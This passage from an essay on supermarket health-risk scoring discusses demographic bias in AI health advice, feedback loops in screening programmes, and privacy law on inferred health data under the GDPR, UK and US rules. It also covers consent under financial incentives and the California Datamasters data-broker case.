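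Some extra caution with very thin users makes sense, because a low BMI can itself be a warning sign of anorexia. But people with larger bodies have eating disorders too, and they got less careful answers even though every question came from an eating-disorder forum. A weight-loss programme is especially likely to have such users.

The biographies imitated accounts in online communities that promote anorexia, and most mentioned an eating disorder outright, so the gaps might be different for ordinary shoppers. The automated ratings matched a clinician's in 74% of the cases the clinician checked. Where they differed, the automated rating was usually too lenient, so the answers were probably less safe overall than their scores indicate.

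In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to develop obesity when the children differed in only one respect, such as family income. The models chose the child from the low-income family in 40 of 42 decisions, and most models usually chose Black and Hispanic children over white children. Obesity is more common in these groups in the United States, so the answers reflect real averages. But the researchers told the models that all other conditions were equal, and asking which child is at higher risk encourages a model to pick one. The study did not test whether the models would give the two families different advice.

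Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that models giving medical advice applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms, inferring identity from the way users wrote. *Dr. Bias* (2025) found differences in the style of medical advice. Advice for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients was longer and more complex, and several differences in length and readability roughly doubled when the researchers considered sex as well as ethnicity. Harder text could matter in a lifestyle programme even if the recommendation is the same, because some people will stop reading it.

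The size of these effects depends on how an experiment signals identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared cues such as a name typical of a group with an explicit statement that the user was, for example, a Black man, and found that the conclusions about bias changed with the cue. Results from biographies that state a user's race therefore may not apply to a supermarket assistant that knows only a customer's name and shopping history. A company would need to test its own assistant with the information and instructions that assistant uses.

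### How responses shape the next model

People's responses to the advice become data for the next model, so a programme that starts by treating two groups equally can gradually come to favour the group that responds more.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and 10% of each have undiagnosed diabetes. In the first year, the programme invites 200 people from each group for a blood test. Half of those invited from A go, but only a quarter of those from B do, perhaps because the clinic is further away. The tests find 10 cases in A and 5 in B. A model that learns from these records will rate A's risk as twice B's, although the disease is equally common in both. The table shows what happens if the programme divides 400 invitations each year in proportion to the previous year's diagnoses, and the rate of undiagnosed diabetes stays at 10% in both groups.

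| Year | Invitations, A | Invitations, B | New diagnoses, A | New diagnoses, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 267 | 133 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 320 | 80 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 356 | 44 | 18 | 1 |

By the fourth year, only about 11 people in B are tested. The model then has almost no data on who in B is at risk, so its predictions for individuals in B also get worse. Meanwhile, the programme looks increasingly successful because total diagnoses rise from 15 to 19.

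The analysts could avoid the mistake in this example by counting diagnoses per person tested instead of per member. In the first year, tests found 10 cases among 100 people in A and 5 among 50 in B, or 10% in both groups. This works only if the people who get tested resemble those who don't. It is safer to also reserve some invitations for randomly chosen people, whatever their scores, and to make the test easier to reach for those who don't respond. UC Davis tried something similar by varying when its staff called.

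The example is deliberately simple, and none of the audits described earlier followed a lifestyle programme through several rounds of retraining. But some of the conditions for such a loop already exist. Several loyalty-card studies in the review by Burgess and colleagues excluded people who never used their cards, and one excluded those who shopped less than once a month. Researchers have practical reasons for this, since they can't measure changes in purchases they can't see. A retailer that used the results to design its next campaign would learn mostly from its regular customers.

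A programme that relies on people's responses can also contact someone too often. *Impact Ambivalence* (2023) describes how people with eating disorders want to look at food content online because they expect it to help, but also try to resist it because they expect it to harm them. If a system counts every click as interest, it will rank a person who keeps opening diet messages against their better judgment among its most successful cases and send them more.

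## Consent, privacy and the reuse of predicted health

People can see the messages a programme sends them but usually can't see the score behind them, and they may never have agreed to be scored. A customer could object that a supermarket had no right to calculate their diabetes score, even if the score was accurate, worked equally well for every ethnic group and led to useful advice.

### Inferring what a customer never said

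A supermarket that calculates a health-risk score from its customers' purchases collects no new data, because it already has their purchase records. The score might also help customers. If a chain could reliably recognise the early signs of ovarian cancer in someone's purchases, it would be hard to defend not telling that person.

People choose whom to tell about their health, and inferring it from other data takes that choice away. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, gives the example of shopping habits that suggest someone is pregnant before she knows it herself.

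The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that information should move only in ways that fit the setting it came from. The *Privacy* chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit* illustrates this with medical records. Many people wouldn't mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are equally sensitive in both cases, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference.

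Nissenbaum's later paper, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five features. The table applies them to a loyalty scheme and to a supermarket that sells diabetes scores to an insurer.

| Feature | Loyalty scheme | Score sold to an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Shopper | Shopper |
| Sender | Shopper | Supermarket |
| Recipient | Supermarket | Insurer |
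| Type of information | Purchases | Chance of diabetes |
| Terms of the transfer | In return for discounts | Under a contract the shopper hasn't seen |

The sale changes everything except the subject, so it clearly breaks the expectations under which the shopper joined. It is harder to judge a supermarket that keeps the score and uses it only to offer a course, because information about groceries has become information about health but hasn't gone to anyone else.

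A practice that breaks people's expectations can still be justified, because it may be better than the old one. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework* (Kumar, 2024) divides the analysis into nine steps, using fitness-tracker data that reach health care as the example. The first five steps describe the practice and the existing norms, and the last four judge the practice against wider moral and political values. In those last steps, a supermarket could argue that preventing diabetes matters more than a shopper's surprise. But if it justifies the score as health care, customers could fairly expect the confidentiality they get from a doctor.

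Other critics want companies to defend the inference itself. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed that a company should have to justify "high-risk" inferences before drawing them, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. The company would explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

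A chain could probably defend using sugar and fibre purchases for a diabetes course, but it would struggle to defend using pregnancy test purchases, even if they improved the predictions slightly. It would also have to show that the score worked, which LexisNexis has not done publicly for its health scores.

Companies could reply that publishing this much would reveal trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would have to be balanced against intellectual property and the freedom to run a business. A probability is also hard to challenge. If a customer scores 20% and never develops diabetes, that doesn't prove the score was wrong, because four in five people with that score should not develop the disease. An individual could dispute a mistaken purchase record, but showing that the score itself was unreliable would take an audit of many customers.

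### Inferred health data in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies. Its definition of health data covers personal data that reveal someone's past, present or future health, so a supermarket's five-year diabetes risk score fits closely. It is less clear whether the shopping records used to produce the score also count as health data.

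The leading decision came from a lawsuit between two German pharmacists. One sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and the other argued that customers had not given explicit consent to the use of their health data. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* explains that the Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, thought the orders might support only "hypothetical or imprecise" conclusions because the buyer may not be the patient.

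In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU held that customers' orders were health data because someone could deduce a person's health from them, whether or not the deduction was correct or the seller wanted to make it. The court added that information customers enter when they join a loyalty programme might support conclusions about their own health and other people's.

The case concerned medicines sold by a pharmacy. If judges applied the same reasoning to food, buying gluten-free bread could count as health data because it suggests coeliac disease, and a shop might need explicit consent to keep a receipt linked to a name. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* warns that the ruling may have unintended consequences for companies that process data. Courts may well decide not to treat every grocery purchase as health data. But a company that calculates a disease score has already inferred something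 about a person's health, so it would have trouble arguing that no such inference was possible.

A supermarket would usually need explicit consent for a diabetes score. Under the CJEU judgment, the company must describe the purpose accurately, fully and in a way that is easy to understand. Signing up for discounts wouldn't be enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them than they have over data they provided themselves. The ruling only partly fixes this, because classifying a score as health data doesn't give a customer a clear way to contest the reasoning behind it.

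The UK's own version of the GDPR covers Tesco's British customers. British courts can take account of EU rulings made after Brexit, including *Lindenapotheke* and an earlier judgment on inferred data, but don't have to follow them. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) discusses the earlier judgment.

In 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined the catalogue company Easylife £1.35 million for inferring customers' health from their purchases. For example, Easylife assumed that someone who bought a jar opener might have arthritis, then telephoned to sell them joint patches. After the company appealed, the regulator reduced the fine to £250,000.

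A draft EU reform leaked in November 2025 would have removed much of this protection. It would have given special protection only to data that "directly reveal" someone's health or another sensitive characteristic, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. Conclusions drawn by profiling would no longer have qualified automatically. The European Commission dropped this change from the version it published, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. Anu Talus, who chaired the board of European data-protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" that the change was dropped (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

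The published proposal still contains an exemption for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. According to a February 2026 note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, the exemption applies only where a company doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remain in the system anyway. A retailer that set out to predict diabetes would not seem to qualify. The campaign group EDRi (2026) argues that the exemption would still weaken protection for sensitive data, both stated and inferred, because companies could keep the data if removing them took disproportionate effort.

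The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data and allow the use of sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so the existing rules on inferred health data still applied.

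### Is opting in a free choice?

Consent to share data means less when refusing is expensive. Suppose an insurer charges £60 a month and takes a third off for members who share their shopping and exercise data. The £20 saving is 2% of what is left after bills for someone with £1,000 to spare, but 20% for someone with £100. The second person is much less free to refuse, even though both give consent by ticking the same box.

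People often accept money for doing inconvenient things, and banning the discount would leave the poorer member £20 worse off. Guinness reported that Ken Murphy, Tesco's chief executive, defended loyalty data in similar terms, saying he didn't mind giving up data if he got the right kind of experience in return. This argument works best when the offer adds to what people already had. If the insurer first raises everyone's premium by £20 and then offers £20 off, people who refuse pay £20 more than before to keep their privacy.

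The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so consent is invalid if people would suffer for refusing. European regulators accept some incentives for consent but expect the company to show that people were still free to refuse. California lets companies pay people for their data if the payment reasonably reflects the data's value to the business and the scheme isn't coercive.

In the United States, workplace health programmes may ask employees for medical information only if taking part is voluntary. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had decided that participation was still voluntary if the incentive was no more than 30% of the cost of insuring the employee alone. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the Commission hadn't adequately explained this decision, but didn't say what percentage would be acceptable. The rule later lapsed.

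Members who decline Walmart's Everyday Health Signals lose only the advice if they still get their food allowance. But if a health plan required members to connect a shopping account to get the allowance, those who had trouble affording food would have little real choice.

In mid-2020, Hirst, Stoffel and colleagues surveyed 1,534 people in the UK about sharing their commercial data, without offering them a benefit for doing so (*Understanding Public Attitudes and Willingness to Share Commercial Data for Health Research*, 2023). About 52% said they would definitely or probably share loyalty-card data with academic researchers, compared with 35% for internet searches and 32% for wearable-device data. When asked about commercial data in general, 61% said they would share it with academic institutions and 43% with private organisations.

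About 65% of respondents under 30 would share loyalty-card data, compared with 37% of those aged 70 or over, who are more likely to have the diseases that health programmes try to prevent. Willingness to share didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, although only 45 respondents were Black. A quarter of respondents wrongly thought that online purchases weren't personal data, which suggests that some people agree to share information without knowing that the law protects it.

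The respondents came from an online panel, and saying yes in a survey didn't commit them to anything. *Investigating the role of socioeconomic factors on attitudes and behaviours* compares stated willingness with actual consent in a long-running British family study. In 2018, 60.7% of 3,768 respondents were willing to share their supermarket data. When the researchers asked for consent in 2023, 511 people gave it, or 8.3% of those invited. The two groups weren't identical, and some people may have ignored the invitation without objecting to it. Still, if a survey suggested that half of a retailer's customers would opt in, the actual share would probably be lower.

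Trust also depends on who asks for the data. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, about 57% of respondents would share health data with health insurers for medical research, while 66% would refuse to share them with technology companies. Payment doesn't seem to be people's main stated reason for sharing. The review *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data* describes a survey of 8,004 users of digital health services in four European countries, in which about 14% would share personal health data for money and 23% for scientific research.

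None of these surveys tested an insurance discount or a food benefit, so they don't show how many people would accept one reluctantly. A programme could reduce the pressure by asking separately about the discount, the health score and any sharing with other companies, and by letting people keep the discount if they refuse the other two. It would collect less data, but the people who agreed would be more likely to have done so willingly.

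### Advice as paternalism or as a service

Jake Hurfurt, head of research at the privacy group Big Brother Watch, objected to Murphy's imagined salt message, saying Tesco had "no right to make judgements about what's in our baskets", Guinness reported. He also described loyalty schemes as mass surveillance of customers.

Susan Michie, who directs the Centre for Behaviour Change at University College London, thought the idea was generally very good for people's health, because they often don't know how much salt their food contains. Her support was conditional on the company telling customers what technology it uses and why, and she thought it would be better still if they could choose which data to give.

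Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A supermarket's message about salt is at most a mild case, because customers can still buy the same products. Supermarkets also constantly steer customers with special offers and aisle-end displays, so a chain that never mentioned salt would still influence how much of it they eat, for example by promoting crisps.

Hurfurt's objection applies more strongly to judgements than to information. At two and a half times the British limit of 6 grams a day, one person's shopping would contain about 450 grams of salt a month. Few people could work that out from the packets, and telling them leaves the decision with them. "Replace these products for the sake of your heart" is a judgement, made by a chain that sells the replacements and doesn't know how many people eat the food or what their doctors have said.

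Asking people whether they want advice would remove most of the difficulty, since requested advice is a service. But few people join voluntary schemes, as the British trial of feedback on ready meals showed, and those who do may already care about their diets. Sending advice to everyone unless they opt out would reach more of the people Michie has in mind, but also more who would resent it. Under European and British law, anyone can stop direct marketing, and the profiling behind it, at any time without giving a reason. If the advice is based on a disease score, the company would normally need explicit consent before sending anything.

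Another objection, which applies even to people who welcome the advice, is that it treats as mistakes choices that are partly outside their control. Someone who finishes work at midnight and buys a ready meal from the only open shop may already know it is salty, but controls neither the price of fresh food nor the hours of the shift. The supermarket has more power over how much salt the customer eats, because it chooses the recipes for its own-brand food and decides what goes on offer. If it cut the salt in its bread and soup by a tenth, customers who kept buying them, including those who pay cash, would eat less salt without anyone scoring them.

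In 2022, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued more broadly that research on changing individuals had produced modest results and had drawn attention away from changing the rules under which people and companies act. Some experimental evidence supports the second claim. Loewenstein and two colleagues reported in 2019 that people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they were also offered a nudge towards green energy. The effect shrank when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with salt messages and food policy.

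But a person with high blood pressure can act on advice today, whereas a change in food prices or working hours might take years. A company can also do both, and Tesco's vouchers for fruit and vegetables at least lower the cost of following its suggestions. Shoppers seem to prefer discounts. In a study that Osman describes in *Behavioural science*, 389 people judged ways of influencing what they buy, and 44.7% preferred discounts on healthy food, more than any other option. Respondents rated technological methods, such as automated suggestions, as slightly less ethical than discounts or labels, though most found all the options fairly ethical.

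Governments have also targeted shops and manufacturers directly. Britain's tax on sugary soft drinks, introduced in 2018, led many manufacturers to reduce the sugar in their recipes. In 2022, England restricted where larger shops could display less healthy food, and in 2025 it restricted multi-buy offers on such food. These measures reach people whose purchases aren't recorded on a loyalty card, but they provide no way to warn a particular customer that their diet is unusually salty.

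### The Datamasters lists

A customer who accepts advice from a supermarket may still worry about who else will receive the prediction behind it. The clearest recent evidence that lists of ill people are for sale is the action California's privacy regulator took against Rickenbacher Data, a Texas broker trading as Datamasters.

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025), Datamasters bought and resold contact details for targeted advertising. It offered 435,245 postal addresses of people listed under Alzheimer's disease, 133,142 under addiction and 857,449 under bladder control. Its "Hispanic Lists" covered more than 20 million people, selected by surname. It also advertised 3,370 models that predicted what consumers would buy, with categories for grocery and health purchases.

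The order doesn't explain how Datamasters' suppliers knew or guessed that someone had a condition. Some people on the Alzheimer's list may have been relatives who bought something for a parent. A list of Hispanic people based on surnames will also include many Filipino Americans, whose families often have Spanish surnames, and leave out Hispanic people without Spanish surnames.

Datamasters sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, but the $45,000 it agreed to pay was for failing to register as a data broker between 1 February and 13 September 2025. California's fine is $200 a day, which comes to $45,000 for those 225 days. The sensitivity of the lists and the number of people on them did not affect the amount. Datamasters offered a consumer database with 219 million records for outright purchase at $9,500, so the fine was less than the price of five copies.

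The company admitted buying and reselling the lists, but neither admitted nor denied the finding that it had filled nationwide orders without removing Californians. Its owner had first told the California Privacy Protection Agency that this happened, and the company later said that his statements were incomplete and inaccurate. The agency ordered the company to delete Californians' data and stop selling it, which probably matters more than the fine. The order doesn't protect people with Alzheimer's disease in other states, such as Nevada.

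### Documented and feared reuse

The Datamasters and Easylife cases show that companies have used known or inferred health conditions for advertising. There is less evidence for the other uses that people fear. Smalley's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients* reports that Michael Macko, the California regulator's head of enforcement, warned that the Datamasters lists could be used "for more than just advertising" in the wrong hands. Nobody has shown that this happened with those lists, but in 2021 Epsilon, a large marketing company, agreed to pay $150 million after admitting that employees had sold consumer lists to people running fraudulent mailings, many of them aimed at older people.

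The best-documented case involving insurance prices concerns driving data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that General Motors sold data on how people drove, and that insurers used the resulting reports to set prices or refuse cover. One recipient was LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which also sells the health scores described earlier. General Motors has since agreed to a $12.75 million penalty in California over sharing data from connected vehicles, according to the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy (2026).

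That case shows how data from one setting can reach an insurer, but the data described driving habits rather than a predicted risk of diabetes. American health insurers generally can't charge individual customers more because they are ill. Life insurers can take health into account, so a supermarket's health predictions would be more useful to them. Some people fear that a life insurer will raise someone's premium because of their groceries, but there is no documented case of this yet.

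Similar concerns arise in employment. The Ada Lovelace Institute imagines a courier company that notices from an employee's work phone that the employee often visits a clinic at lunchtime, infers an illness, and considers it when deciding promotions. In 2016 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American employers were hiring outside firms to predict which workers might fall ill, so that the firms could send those workers advice. The firms said they gave employers only group totals. American law forbids employers to discriminate against a worker because of a disability, including one they wrongly believe the worker has. But an applicant who isn't called for an interview would rarely find out why.

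Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose can't normally use it for an incompatible one. A supermarket that got consent to use a customer's diabetes-risk score to offer a diabetes course would need a new legal basis to sell the score to a life insurer. In the United States, much of the protection depends on who holds the data.

### Consumer data outside HIPAA

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers health plans, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and companies that handle patient data for them. It protects the record when a supermarket's pharmacy fills a prescription for a diabetes drug, but usually not when the same customer buys glucose tablets at an ordinary till. It also doesn't cover loyalty-card histories, internet searches, most data from fitness watches and diet apps, or data brokers' marketing files.

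If a health plan buys a member's shopping history and adds it to their file, HIPAA protects the plan's copy but not the retailer's. Protection under a programme like Everyday Health Signals could therefore depend on whether the retailer handles the data on the plan's behalf or for its own customers.

The FTC can act when a company outside HIPAA misleads people about their data. In 2023 it reached a $1.5 million settlement with GoodRx, a drug-discount service, over allegations that the company had shared details of users' medicines and conditions with advertising companies. Such enforcement protects people mainly after a violation has occurred.

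Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, is closer to the European approach. It covers information that identifies a person's health, including what an algorithm infers from non-health data. A company needs consent to collect this information unless it needs the information to provide something the customer requested. It needs separate consent to share the information and a signed authorisation to sell it. Customers can sue companies that violate the act.

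Washington's attorney general says that a record of someone buying toiletries isn't ordinarily health data, but a pregnancy score based on such purchases is. By that reasoning, a supermarket in the state could keep its receipts but would need a customer's consent to calculate a diabetes score from them, unless the customer had asked for the score.

California's Delete Act requires data brokers, companies that most people have never heard of, to register with the state every year. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker, and brokers have had to process these requests since August. More than 475,000 people had used the service by mid-August, according to the Governor of California's *California takes historic action against data brokers* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the state's population.

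The Act can't reach a broker that hasn't registered, so the state fines companies like Datamasters for failing to do so. It also doesn't cover data a company collected from its own customers, so a supermarket could keep its loyalty-card records. Other Californian rules apply to those records, and they treat inferences as personal information. In August 2026, for example, CalPrivacy fined the broker LocateSmarter $116,490 for registering late and for requiring people to give part of their Social Security number to opt out. Its files sometimes included an inference that a person was "litigious".

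### How privacy rules can hide unfair treatment

The GDPR restricts the use of ethnicity data in the same way as health data, so a company may be unable to check whether its diabetes score works equally well for every ethnic group. A retailer that never records ethnicity protects its customers from being targeted by ethnicity, but it also can't find out whether its model misses most of the future diabetes cases in one group.

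Asking for consent would help only if enough people agreed. Suppose a retailer wants to audit 10,000 customers, 500 of whom belong to a small ethnic group. If 8.3% agree, as in the British family study, the audit will include about 42 people from that group. If 10% of them develop diabetes, the estimate of sensitivity will be based on about four cases, far too few for a useful audit. The people who agree may also differ from the rest. Of those who consented in the family study, 67.1% were women.

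The EU's AI Act already lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. A supermarket's food recommendations probably aren't high-risk, so this permission doesn't cover them. The Commission has proposed a new article that would allow such checks more widely in exceptional cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq reports that the article would cover companies that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems. European data-protection authorities want to limit the wider permission to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the AI Act changes, including those on processing sensitive data, on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional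 agreement*.

Companies such as Deloitte sometimes avoid the problem by guessing ethnicity, partly from surnames. But an auditor's file of people with Hispanic surnames could contain the same names as Datamasters' "Hispanic Lists". A rule that banned both lists would protect people from the advertiser, but it would also stop the auditor from finding out whether a health programme was leaving those people out.

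British law allows organisations to process data on ethnicity and health to check whether they treat groups equally, but not to use them to make decisions about particular people. A retailer could follow the same principle by giving the ethnicity data to an outside research body, which would return only the model's error rates for each group. The marketing department would not see any individual customer's ethnicity, though customers would still have to trust the research body with it.
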